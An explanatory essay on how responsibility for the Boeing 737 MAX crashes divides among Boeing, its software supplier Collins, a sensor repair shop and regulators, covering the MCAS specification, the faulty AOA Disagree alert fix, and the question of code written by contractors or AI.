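# Responsibility for software defects when contractors build the parts: the Boeing 737 MAX and AI-written code

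## The two crashes, the companies involved, and three meanings of responsibility

When software in a product fails and harms someone, it is usually clear who is responsible if one firm designed, wrote, tested and sold the whole product. Responsibility can be less clear with airliners, because many firms make the parts and the aircraft's manufacturer may not have written the code that failed. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing decided what the aircraft's flight-control software should do, and a supplier wrote the code. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people on board.

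The 737 MAX is a twin-engine passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017. It is the fourth generation of a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous generation's, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts only when a pilot is flying by hand, the wing flaps are up, and the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. A swiveling vane on each side of the aircraft, called an AOA sensor, measures this angle, but the original MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could set it off.

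### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, Indonesia, on the morning of 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. A day earlier, after repeated speed and altitude warnings, engineers in Denpasar had replaced the plane's left AOA sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded that Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had most likely miscalibrated it, and the check after installation did not catch the error. The fault appeared on the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric drive to the stabilizer. They flew on using the manual trim wheel. After landing, they reported some of the faults, but not the stall warning that had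 run throughout the flight or their use of the cutout switches.

So the morning crew took off without that knowledge. The stall warning began shaking the control column as the nose lifted off the runway, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with the electric trim switch. Releasing that switch reset MCAS, which issued another nose-down command five seconds later (FAA, 2020). The cycle repeated more than twenty times in just over six minutes, while the first officer looked for and then read through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Near the end, the captain handed over the controls without saying how much he had been trimming. The first officer's trim corrections were too short. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft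 still crashed into the Java Sea.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. In KNKT's view, this made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong, though the agency also criticised how the two pilots communicated and shared the work.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves without anyone commanding it. The aircraft stayed in service.

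Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The left sensor's reading jumps to 74.5 degrees shortly after liftoff, while the right one never exceeds 15.3. The American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, so miscalibration was not the explanation this time. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian bureau had omitted the evidence for this from its final report.

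MCAS first activated as the flaps finished retracting, and ran for nine seconds. It activated again five seconds after the captain's first attempt to trim the nose back up. The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The same step had saved the flight from Denpasar, and it did block a third MCAS command. But the stabilizer was already well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. The first officer tried to trim by hand but reported that it was not working. The crew held the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. After about two and a half minutes, they evidently turned the electric drive back on and trimmed briefly, and MCAS activated for the fourth time. The aircraft hit farmland six minutes after takeoff. Three days later the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

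There is good evidence that the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed. The same claim is often made about the Ethiopian crew, but it needs a qualification, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline flying the aircraft four months before that crash. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding on missing documentation misleading for this reason. A written notice is much less than training, but it could matter in deciding how much responsibility Boeing bears for the second accident.

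### Who built and approved the aircraft

Boeing is the 737's integrator, meaning the company that designs the whole aircraft, joins its parts together and sells it. Its suppliers, or contractors, come in tiers. A first-tier supplier sells directly to the integrator and often provides a complete system, such as a flight control computer. It may buy sensors, circuit boards or blocks of software from second-tier suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. A mistake can enter at any level and reach the integrator inside a finished unit that nobody higher up opens.

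The specification, a written description of what a part must do, connects each level to the next. For flight software, it is a long set of requirements about inputs and outputs, for instance that the stabilizer should move by a certain amount when a certain reading passes a certain value. The supplier builds to the specification and shows that it has done so. A part can still be defective in two ways: it can do exactly what the specification asks when the specification asks for something dangerous, or it can depart from a good specification without anyone noticing. MCAS is mainly an example of the first. The AOA Disagree alert, a cockpit message meant to appear when the two AOA sensors differ, is closer to the second. KNKT found that the certified design had the alert on every 737 MAX, but that the software, which came from a subcontractor, displayed it only on aircraft with an optional gauge,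 which Lion Air had not chosen.

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and every aircraft built under it must match that certified design. On 8 March 2017, the FAA amended Boeing's 737 type certificate to include the first MAX model, because regulators classed the aircraft as the twelfth variation on the 737 of 1967. Boeing holds the certificate, which covers the whole design, including suppliers' parts.

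A certificate records that the regulator accepted a design, which does not guarantee that the design is safe. Boeing and the FAA both took the position that the MAX had met the rules, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe", in remarks reported in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report, and their senior member said the inquiry had started from its conclusion. That dispute does not change the fact that two aircraft of a model that Boeing and the FAA both considered compliant crashed.

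The main parties, then, are these:

- Boeing, the integrator, which specified MCAS, held the type certificate and sold the aircraft.
- Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft electronics, which wrote the MCAS code to Boeing's specification.
- Rosemount Aerospace, now also part of Collins Aerospace, which made the AOA sensors.
- Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, which operated the two aircraft and trained their crews.
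- The FAA, which approved the design. It delegates some of the certification work to Boeing employees, its authorized representatives, who act on the agency's behalf.

Xtra Aerospace is not on the list because it only repaired one sensor and had no part in designing or building the aircraft. Its role in the Lion Air crash is still a good reason to be careful with the word "responsible".

### Cause, accountability and liability

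Saying that a firm was responsible for a crash may mean only that it helped cause it. This causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm, and it is nearly always shared. KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, including the design and certification of MCAS, the miscalibrated sensor, the missing alert and the crew's handling of the aircraft. One of its investigators, Nurcahyo Utomo, said the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent (AviTrader, 2019). By that test, a sensor technician in Florida is as much a cause as the company that designed MCAS. The test is useful for preventing accidents, since removing any one factor may prevent a crash, but it is not much help in deciding who should pay, because it does not rank the factors.

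KNKT states that its reports do not imply blame or liability, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau works under the same international rule. Their findings are the best available evidence on what happened, but they do not settle the legal questions. Courts tend to pick out the cause that bears on the case in front of them. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerned a criminal charge that Boeing had misled the FAA about MCAS. The court attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system and did not mention a repair shop. The two accounts do not really conflict, since the investigators' is an engineering list of causes and the court's is background to a fraud case.

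Accountability, by contrast, means being required to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, which need not involve money. The House committee held five hearings, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and interviewed officials from Boeing and the FAA. It could not award bereaved families anything, but it could rewrite the law under which both organisations worked. The FAA had to explain its conduct to the committee although it had written none of the software. Xtra answered to the FAA, which revoked the company's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

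Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It exists only where a legal rule creates it, and that rule may not closely follow what caused the harm. A firm can owe compensation for a part it never touched, or owe nothing for an accident it helped cause. The criminal case against Boeing shows how narrow the legal question can be. In 2021, prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The charge concerned what the employees had told the regulator, so it would have been the same whoever had written the code. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts, and a later agreement ended the prosecution.

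A house fire shows how the three kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. Suppose a couple pay a builder for a house, and the builder hires an electrician and supplies a drawing of the wiring. The electrician leaves a joint loose. A town inspector glances at the work and signs the form, the builder closes up the wall, and a year later the joint overheats and the house burns down. The electrician's loose joint is the most direct cause. But the couple paid the builder for a sound house, so in most legal systems they can claim against the builder, who may then try to recover the money from the electrician. The inspector may have to explain to their employer why they signed the form, and might lose the job while owing the couple nothing.

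Small changes to the story shift these burdens. Suppose the joint was perfect but the builder's drawing called for cable too thin to feed an electric oven. The electrician followed the drawing, so the mistake is now the builder's, even though the electrician fitted the cable that burned. Perhaps the electrician should have noticed and spoken up, but that is hard to settle because it depends on how much a specialist owes a customer who has given precise instructions. Or suppose the joint was loose and the electrician has since gone bankrupt. The cause and the couple's claim are unchanged, but the builder can no longer recover anything and bears the whole loss.

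If the builder had used a wiring robot, nobody could call the robot before a licensing board or send it a bill, and the firm that made it would never have seen the house. Similarly, companies now have AI systems write code that they would once have written themselves or ordered from a contractor. When faulty code hurts people, does it matter for causal responsibility, accountability or liability that a contractor or an AI system wrote it, rather than the company itself?

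## Specifying a system and writing its code: who did what on MCAS

Whether it matters who wrote faulty code depends partly on the kind of fault. In an implementation fault, the code departs from its requirement. For example, a factory orders software that sounds an alarm when a tank reaches 100 degrees, and the programmer types 1,000. In a specification fault, the requirement itself is wrong. If the tank bursts at 200 degrees and the factory asks for an alarm at 1,000, a programmer who types 1,000 has delivered what the factory ordered, but the tank will burst before the alarm sounds.

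Most software tests compare what the code does with its specification, so they are much better at finding implementation faults than specification faults. If the specification is wrong, a tester working from it will expect the wrong result and pass the code that produces it. Code can therefore meet its specification and still kill people. To find a specification fault, somebody has to understand the physical system the software controls. On MCAS, nearly all the decisions that proved dangerous were about what the software should do, and Boeing made them.

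### What Boeing asked for

US rules do not allow an airliner's controls to become lighter as it approaches a stall, when the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. Lighter controls make it easier for a pilot to pull the nose up too far. Boeing's tests and analysis during early design indicated that the MAX's larger engines would probably cause this problem, so Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS. According to KNKT, Boeing also had a commercial reason for adding MCAS, which made the MAX handle enough like the previous 737 for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

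Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the company's 767 already had a version of it, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the second crash, bringing in NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how the agency had approved the aircraft's flight controls.

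Boeing first wanted MCAS for wind-up turns, in which a test pilot flies fast and keeps tightening the turn. These required 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and left it at about 0.65 degrees at high speed. The change added low-speed values to a table in the software and allowed one activation to move the stabilizer about four times as far.

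MCAS moves the stabilizer at roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so it reached the original limit in just over two seconds and takes more than nine to reach the new one. If nobody trimmed the nose back up in between, using up all 4.2 degrees would take seven activations at the original limit and two at the new one.

The larger limit would have mattered less if MCAS had been harder to set off and easier to stop. The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, each of which reads the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. Only one computer runs MCAS on any given flight, and they alternate, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft powers up. Lion Air 610 was that aircraft's first flight of the day, so MCAS used the left sensor, which was miscalibrated. The right sensor gave accurate readings throughout, but MCAS did not use them.

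Boeing also chose to let MCAS act again five seconds after each use of the trim switch. This is reasonable when the sensor reading is correct, since the aircraft may still be close to a stall. But a faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not stop MCAS from moving the tail either. Normally on a 737, pulling the column back interrupts any electric nose-down command. Boeing had to disable this protection while MCAS was running, because a pilot in a wind-up turn pulls back the whole time and would have blocked MCAS when the aircraft needed it.

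### How Boeing rated the danger

Boeing had a procedure that should have caught problems like these. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each failure as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as Major, meaning it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload.

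That rating made the single sensor acceptable. Under the figures KNKT used, a Major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a Hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, which generally requires readings from two sensors. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours at the time of the Lion Air crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor-hours, which meets the Major limit but is ten times too frequent for Hazardous. One failure is a poor basis for a rate, and Boeing's longer record gives a lower one. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stall warnings during or soon after takeoff, mostly because of bad AOA readings. That is about one in 10 million hours, right at the Hazardous limit. It also means Boeing knew such failures happened.

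Because of the Major rating, Boeing also didn't have to do two further analyses, which manufacturers must do only for failures they have rated Hazardous or Catastrophic. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each component in turn and trace what happens when it fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work back to the failures that could produce it. KNKT thought the first analysis would have exposed the reliance on one sensor, so the mistaken rating excused Boeing from the work most likely to show that the rating was wrong.

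Boeing based its rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning or the nose dropping, hold the nose up without unusual skill or strength, and promptly trim away the load on the column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It expected a response within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In three seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, about a third of the new limit.

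Pilots tested the malfunction in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set off MCAS, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the shaking control column and conflicting instruments that the Lion Air crew faced along with the moving stabilizer.

When Boeing raised the limit in 2016, it reviewed the ratings and left them unchanged. Simulator pilots had found the malfunction more serious at high speed, where the limit had barely changed, so Boeing still treated high speed as the worst case. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone tried the full 2.5 degrees. In its account of Boeing's assessment, pilots tried it and rated it Minor, but in its own analysis KNKT found that nobody had simulated it. Either way, Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and decided that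 several would be no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back each time.

Boeing's study of combined failures had a similar weakness. It examined the worst case for the AOA sensors, in which one fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading, but did not separately examine other sensor failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found this inadequate for identifying the hazards of a single faulty sensor. A single faulty sensor seems less serious than two but is much more likely, and on the MAX it could activate MCAS.

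Boeing's safety documents also fell behind the design. Its safety analysis covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the larger limit but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so KNKT thought the agency's flight-control specialists might not have known about the change. The review team also found that Boeing had not followed its own instructions for safe design, because it relied mainly on pilots before trying to remove the hazard.

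### What the pilots did, and where the investigators disagree

On Lion Air 610, the captain began pulling on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds. On the previous flight, the crew went through twelve activations over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they turned to the cutout switches. KNKT found the slow trimming understandable, because the pilots were reacting to a heavy column and did not know about MCAS. It was also harder to recognise that the runaway procedure applied, because a runaway stabilizer normally keeps moving and this one stopped and started. At the end, the force on the column was 103 pounds. The certification rules allow at most 75, and only briefly and with both hands.

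The investigators agree on the role of MCAS and the false sensor readings but disagree on what else to blame, especially for the second crash. The Ethiopian bureau's statement of probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, concentrates on MCAS and the bad sensor data. The bureau attributed the sensor's failure to "production quality defects". American and French investigators instead blamed a bird strike for the failure and named pilot error as a critical contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. One criticism of the crew is that they left the engines at takeoff thrust, which SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports. The disagreement was serious enough that the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual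 step" of publishing its comments itself.

KNKT's findings on the first crash are somewhere between these positions. It counted the crew's handling as one of its nine factors, but it concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. The NTSB criticized the Ethiopian crew, but in September 2019 it also recommended that the FAA make Boeing reconsider those assumptions, taking account of all the alerts a crew might face at once. The two criticisms are compatible, because pilots can mishandle an emergency that a better specification would have prevented.

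There is strong evidence that the fault in MCAS was in the specification. On both flights, it activated under the conditions and repeated at the interval that Boeing had set. KNKT found that each command on the Lion Air flight stayed within the 2.5-degree limit. Neither agency's statement of causes includes an error in the MCAS code. Boeing's repair is further evidence, because it changed what the software was meant to do. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. These changes correspond to the first three safety issues on the FAA's list: reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

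The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, but this does not necessarily mean the code was at fault, because requirements come at several levels. A broad requirement might be that pilots can easily counteract any likely malfunction, as FAA rules demand of flight controls. Detailed requirements set the sensor, the limit and the delay before MCAS can act again. Code can satisfy all the detailed requirements while the finished system fails the broad one. If the programmers received only the detailed requirements and their code met them, the error was in the specification.

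### What the suppliers did

Collins wrote the MCAS code and also documented a safety analysis in December 2016, nine months after Boeing decided to raise the limit and three months before the FAA approved the aircraft. Collins has said in court filings that it only executed Boeing's design. This fits what the investigators found about the code, but the safety analysis makes it a little harder to accept as a description of all of Collins's work, since analysing a system's safety involves thinking about how it might fail.

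How much harder depends on what the analysis covered. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported finding no analysis after Revision C, but it worked largely from documents held by Boeing and may not have seen Collins's. Alternatively, Collins may have analysed an earlier revision. After the crashes, a former Collins engineer said that a design relying on one sensor should have raised concerns. That is one person's view in hindsight, but the people writing the code could have seen for themselves that the design relied on a single sensor.

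Rosemount, which made the AOA sensors, had a smaller role. Lion Air's engineers replaced the aircraft's original left sensor because it had become unreliable in the cold. That original sensor did not set off MCAS, and KNKT did not list its failure among the nine contributing factors. Rosemount also made the replacement, but Xtra Aerospace had since repaired it.

Xtra did this work in November 2017. After replacing the assembly that holds the vane, its technicians had to realign the resolvers, which convert the vane's position into an electrical signal. They used a different measuring instrument from the one in Collins's maintenance manual. The instrument was accurate enough, but it had a switch for absolute or relative angles. When investigators tried the procedure, they found that leaving the switch on "relative" could misalign both resolvers without the final test detecting it. Xtra had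 no written instructions for the instrument, and the FAA had not noticed. KNKT thought the switch might explain the miscalibration. Xtra settled with the FAA but disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Malaysiakini.

This was the hardware equivalent of an implementation fault, because the sensor's design was sound but the repair departed from it. The check after installation should have caught the problem, since a sensor that the NTSB and Boeing deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees failed that check. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded the test values, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

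The Lion Air crash therefore combined careless work by one firm with a bad specification by another. If the NTSB is right about the bird, the Ethiopian crash required no careless work on the sensor, because the specification was dangerous enough on its own. Even if the Ethiopian bureau is right about production defects, an aircraft manufacturer has to plan for sensor failures, which can have many causes.

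### The $9-an-hour engineers

In June 2019 Bloomberg reported that Boeing and its subcontractors had used temporary workers earning as little as $9 an hour to develop and test software for the MAX. Many people took this to mean that underpaid, outsourced programmers had written the software that crashed the aircraft.

According to the reporting, engineers from HCL, an Indian software company, had worked on the MAX's flight displays, and engineers from Cyient, another Indian firm, had worked on software for flight-test equipment. Boeing said it had not relied on either company for MCAS.

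The reports show that Boeing and its suppliers used low-cost contract labour on the MAX, and a former Boeing engineer recalled that HCL's code often needed many rounds of correction. This is a reasonable cause for concern about how Boeing managed software, but it is not evidence about MCAS. Boeing has an obvious interest in denying a connection, so its denial alone should not settle the matter, but the denial is consistent with the fact that Collins wrote the MCAS code.

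The theory would be a poor explanation even if the denial were false. Experienced, well-paid programmers working faithfully from the same specification would have written software that read one sensor and kept pushing the nose down. Higher pay might have helped only if it had attracted programmers who would question the specification, and if Boeing had listened to them.

### When should a programmer object?

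Holding the customer responsible for specification faults and the supplier for implementation faults works well enough when the programmer cannot see the danger. Someone who knows nothing about tanks has no reason to doubt an alarm set at 1,000 degrees. But a programmer who has written alarms for fifty similar tanks and has never seen one set above 150 should at least ask whether somebody added a zero by mistake. Asking takes a few minutes, and the programmer has good reason to think that silence could get people killed.

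The MCAS case is harder because only part of the danger was visible in the requirements. A programmer could have seen that MCAS used one sensor and could act again after a reset, but Boeing's reasons for thinking this safe were less visible. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate documents, outside the database it used to manage requirements. It also found no obvious process for checking that the assumptions still held as the design changed. So someone could have had the dangerous requirements without knowing that Boeing was relying on pilots to react within three seconds.

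Collins could fairly argue that it had to trust Boeing on such matters. Boeing had the flight-test results, the simulator and the overall view of the aircraft, and a supplier cannot repeat its customer's safety analysis for every requirement. Relying on a single sensor is also not always a mistake, since a Major rating allows it. If a programmer had asked about this, Boeing could have replied that it had used the FAA's guidance to rate the failure as Major, and most programmers would probably have accepted that.

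On the other hand, Collins specializes in aircraft electronics and would have known that sensors fail. If its engineers did not know why Boeing was content with one sensor, they had reason to ask. The former engineer's criticism seems right to that extent, but it is easy to overstate, because the importance of that question is much clearer after two crashes than it was among thousands of other requirements.

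The change in 2016 provided a better opportunity. Anyone comparing the new table with the old one could have seen the limit rise from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and, without knowing anything about pilots, asked whether the safety analysis covered the larger figure. An accurate answer would have been that Boeing had reviewed the hazard ratings but had not updated the stabilizer safety assessment. That might have led someone to look again, although Boeing might also have said that high speed was still the worst case and done nothing more.

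How far a programmer should go depends on how serious the harm could be and how sure they are. If a requirement only looks odd, a written question to the customer is enough. If it could cause a crash and the customer's answer does not deal with the problem, the programmer should raise it with their own company's safety staff, who have more standing to press the customer. Refusing to write the code makes sense when the danger is clear and nobody will act on it. A refusal may achieve little if the customer can give the work to someone else, so the objection should be in writing and reach people who can change the design.

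Boeing, not Collins, would still be responsible for the MCAS specification, because Boeing chose the sensor arrangement, the limit and the reset. That would be true whether or not anyone had questioned those choices. If Collins engineers recognised the danger and said nothing, that was a separate failure, and Collins would be responsible for it.

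## Accepting faulty work from a supplier: the AOA Disagree alert

Boeing wanted the AOA Disagree alert on every 737 MAX, but its supplier, Collins, wrote software that showed it on fewer than one aircraft in five. If Boeing was responsible for MCAS because it chose what the software should do, Collins seems responsible here because it received a good specification and wrote something else. In 2019 Boeing publicly pointed to the supplier's software. But Boeing had also tested and accepted that software, and later knew about the fault for more than a year without telling airlines, according to a 2020 report by the staff of the House Transportation Committee, who traced the fault through both companies' records.

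### How the fault got in

The alert should appear on the pilots' main flight display when the left and right AOA sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2006, after a customer asked for it, Boeing made the alert standard on the previous generation of the 737. The AOA indicator is an optional dial on the same display that shows the angle itself. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the indicator.

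Boeing changed its instructions on whether the alert should depend on the indicator. In January 2014, after a joint review of the software with Collins, Boeing required the alert to depend on it. In June, Collins engineers checking the high-level requirements noticed that the one for the alert did not specify this either way, so they sent Boeing a change request. It is unclear why the requirements they were checking did not include the January decision. At another joint review in November, Boeing replied that the alert should not depend on the indicator. In January and April 2015, Collins delivered versions of the software that followed this instruction.

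Until then, Collins had handled an unclear requirement well by asking before it relied on a guess. The trouble came from the fix for a different problem. On 14 May 2015, Boeing opened a problem report, the formal record of a software fault, because the alert could appear at the same time as the AOA Fail Flag, which means that the display has no valid AOA reading from one of the sensors. Comparing an invalid reading with a valid one is meaningless, so the alert should stay off, but the software was still making the comparison.

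Collins changed the software on 14 July. The new version showed the alert only if the indicator was on the display. This makes sense if the flag replaced the indicator whenever the data were invalid, because a visible indicator would then mean valid data. But on an aircraft without the indicator, the alert could never appear.

Suppose the two readings differ by enough to set off the alert. Whether it should appear then depends only on whether the data are valid, but whether it did appear depended on the software version and the aircraft's equipment:

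| Indicator fitted? | Sensor data | What Boeing wanted | Early 2015 versions | After the July fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Valid | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Yes | Invalid | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| No | Valid | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| No | Invalid | No alert | Alert | No alert |

The fix corrected the behaviour with invalid data, but it also removed the AOA Disagree alert from aircraft that had valid data and no AOA indicator. Checking directly whether the data was valid would have given the right result every time.

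### Why the retest missed it

Boeing employees retested the software, recorded the Fail Flag problem as "resolved", and on 29 July closed the problem report and accepted Collins's fix. The report was about the flag and the alert appearing together. The flag is part of the indicator, so a tester could see it only on a display that had the indicator, and the new software worked correctly on those displays. A retest that checked only for the reported problem was therefore bound to pass.

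To find the side effect, someone had to feed two valid but disagreeing readings to a display without the indicator. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Engineers usually guard against regressions by rerunning earlier tests after every change, including tests that seem unrelated to it. The missing test here was simple, since it covered the alert's basic function on the most common version of the aircraft. Boeing found the fault during routine tests two years later.

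A customer cannot examine every small change from scratch, and Collins knew its code better than Boeing did. But the two companies had discussed whether the alert should depend on the indicator, and Boeing had settled the question only eight months before the fix. Anyone who read the new condition with that decision in mind could have seen that it conflicted. This criticism applies at least as much to Collins, whose engineers had raised the question.

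Much of this history comes from a letter that Collins's lawyer sent the committee in June 2019, and Collins had an interest in drawing attention to Boeing's part. But the committee's staff also had records of the reviews and the problem report, which includes Boeing's retest and acceptance.

### What Boeing did once it knew

On 10 August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing told Collins in a new problem report that the alert should not depend on the indicator. Boeing's systems engineers, pilots and crew operations specialists reviewed the fault and concluded that it did not reduce safety. In September the company decided to postpone the repair until a software update planned for 2020, when it expected a larger model, the MAX 10, to enter service. One of Boeing's authorized representatives, acting for the FAA, agreed.

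Leaving a minor repair until the next software release can be reasonable, but Boeing's failure to tell airlines is harder to defend. The August problem report included a note about telling them through a Fleet Team Digest, a notice Boeing uses for problems on aircraft in service. In October, a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague, "I still think we need a bulletin", so that pilots would know what they might be missing. The colleague preferred the digest, because Boeing did not consider the alert a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for its absence. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told the committee in 2019 that he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers.

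Airlines had no reason to suspect a problem. Boeing had told them that the alert was standard across the MAX fleet, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). In August 2018, a year after finding the fault, Boeing issued Lion Air a manual that pictured the alert and explained when it would appear. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the indicator, so the alert did not work on either aircraft that crashed.

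The committee's staff estimated that Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018, and that about 200 of them had no working alert. They said Boeing knowingly delivered all 200. This is a slight overstatement, because Boeing made the first deliveries before it discovered the fault.

The staff also wrote that Boeing had in effect chosen to conceal the fault. The evidence for a deliberate plan to hide it is weak, since Boeing's employees drafted a notice and recorded the deferral in certification documents. The committee dates that record to September 2017, while American Machinist, reporting on a government audit memo, puts it in October. But Boeing did not notify the FAA directly until after the Lion Air crash. An FAA official complained that the company had waited 13 months, in a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2019). Boeing also gave Lion Air a manual describing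 a feature that Boeing knew did not work on most of the fleet.

Boeing moved much faster after the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018 it sent airlines a bulletin that listed the alert among the possible signs of a faulty AOA sensor and noted that this applied only to aircraft with the indicator. Eight days later it gave Collins revised requirements, and the FAA certified the corrected software on 25 February 2019. The repair took about three and a half months, though Boeing had been prepared to wait nearly three years for it. The Ethiopian crash came 13 days after the FAA's approval, and Boeing delivered only one aircraft with the new software before the FAA grounded the MAX.

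The public learned of the fault from news reports at the end of April 2019. Boeing first said, in its *737 MAX Updates* (2019), that the alert "was not activated as intended". On 5 May it added, in a statement that ASDNews (2019) reprinted, that the software delivered to it had linked the alert to the indicator. This was true, but Boeing did not mention that it had itself briefly required the link in 2014, or that it had retested and accepted the software in 2015. Boeing also said that its senior leaders had not known about the problem before the Lion Air crash. At a hearing in October 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee, "We made a mistake."

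### Did the missing alert matter?

Boeing argued that the alert and the indicator gave pilots "supplemental information only". Pilots fly by their speed, altitude and attitude displays and the stall warning, and no procedure required them to act on the alert. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, similarly told lawmakers in May 2019 that pilots had other ways to detect a failed sensor, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. An FAA review board had decided three months earlier that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe.

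KNKT listed the missing alert as a contributing factor and concluded that its absence significantly reduced the crew's awareness of their situation. Boeing's argument is fairly strong for the accident flight, because the pilots were already dealing with several warnings and another message with no procedure attached might not have helped much. They also did not know that MCAS existed, so they would not have understood why the nose kept dropping even if they had learned that a sensor was wrong.

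The alert would probably have been more useful on the previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain's incomplete report after landing covered only the three faults that had appeared as messages or warning lights, and KNKT thought the crew would most likely have recorded an AOA Disagree message too. Working from the captain's report, the engineer in Jakarta followed the instructions for an altitude disagreement and flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments. Those instructions did not call for a check of the AOA readings, but the instructions for an AOA Disagree message did. With a working alert, the engineer would have had a good chance of finding the faulty sensor before the aircraft flew again, though the check in Denpasar had already missed the same error.

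Boeing's argument also depended on how the industry had treated the alert on earlier aircraft. Before the MAX, a bad AOA reading on a 737 could cause false warnings and misleading instruments, but on the MAX it could also make MCAS push the nose down, so it was more important to know about a bad sensor. Boeing thought it safe to defer the repair partly because maintenance crews would still receive messages about a stuck or bent sensor. Those messages did not help with Lion Air's replacement sensor, which gave the wrong angle but was neither stuck nor bent.

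The argument that a working alert would have helped is weaker for the Ethiopian crash. The crew thought of the cutout switches without it, and their main difficulty came afterwards, when they could not move the stabilizer back by hand. The alert might still have helped them connect their warnings with Boeing's bulletin, which by then had listed it as a possible sign of the failure that could set off MCAS.

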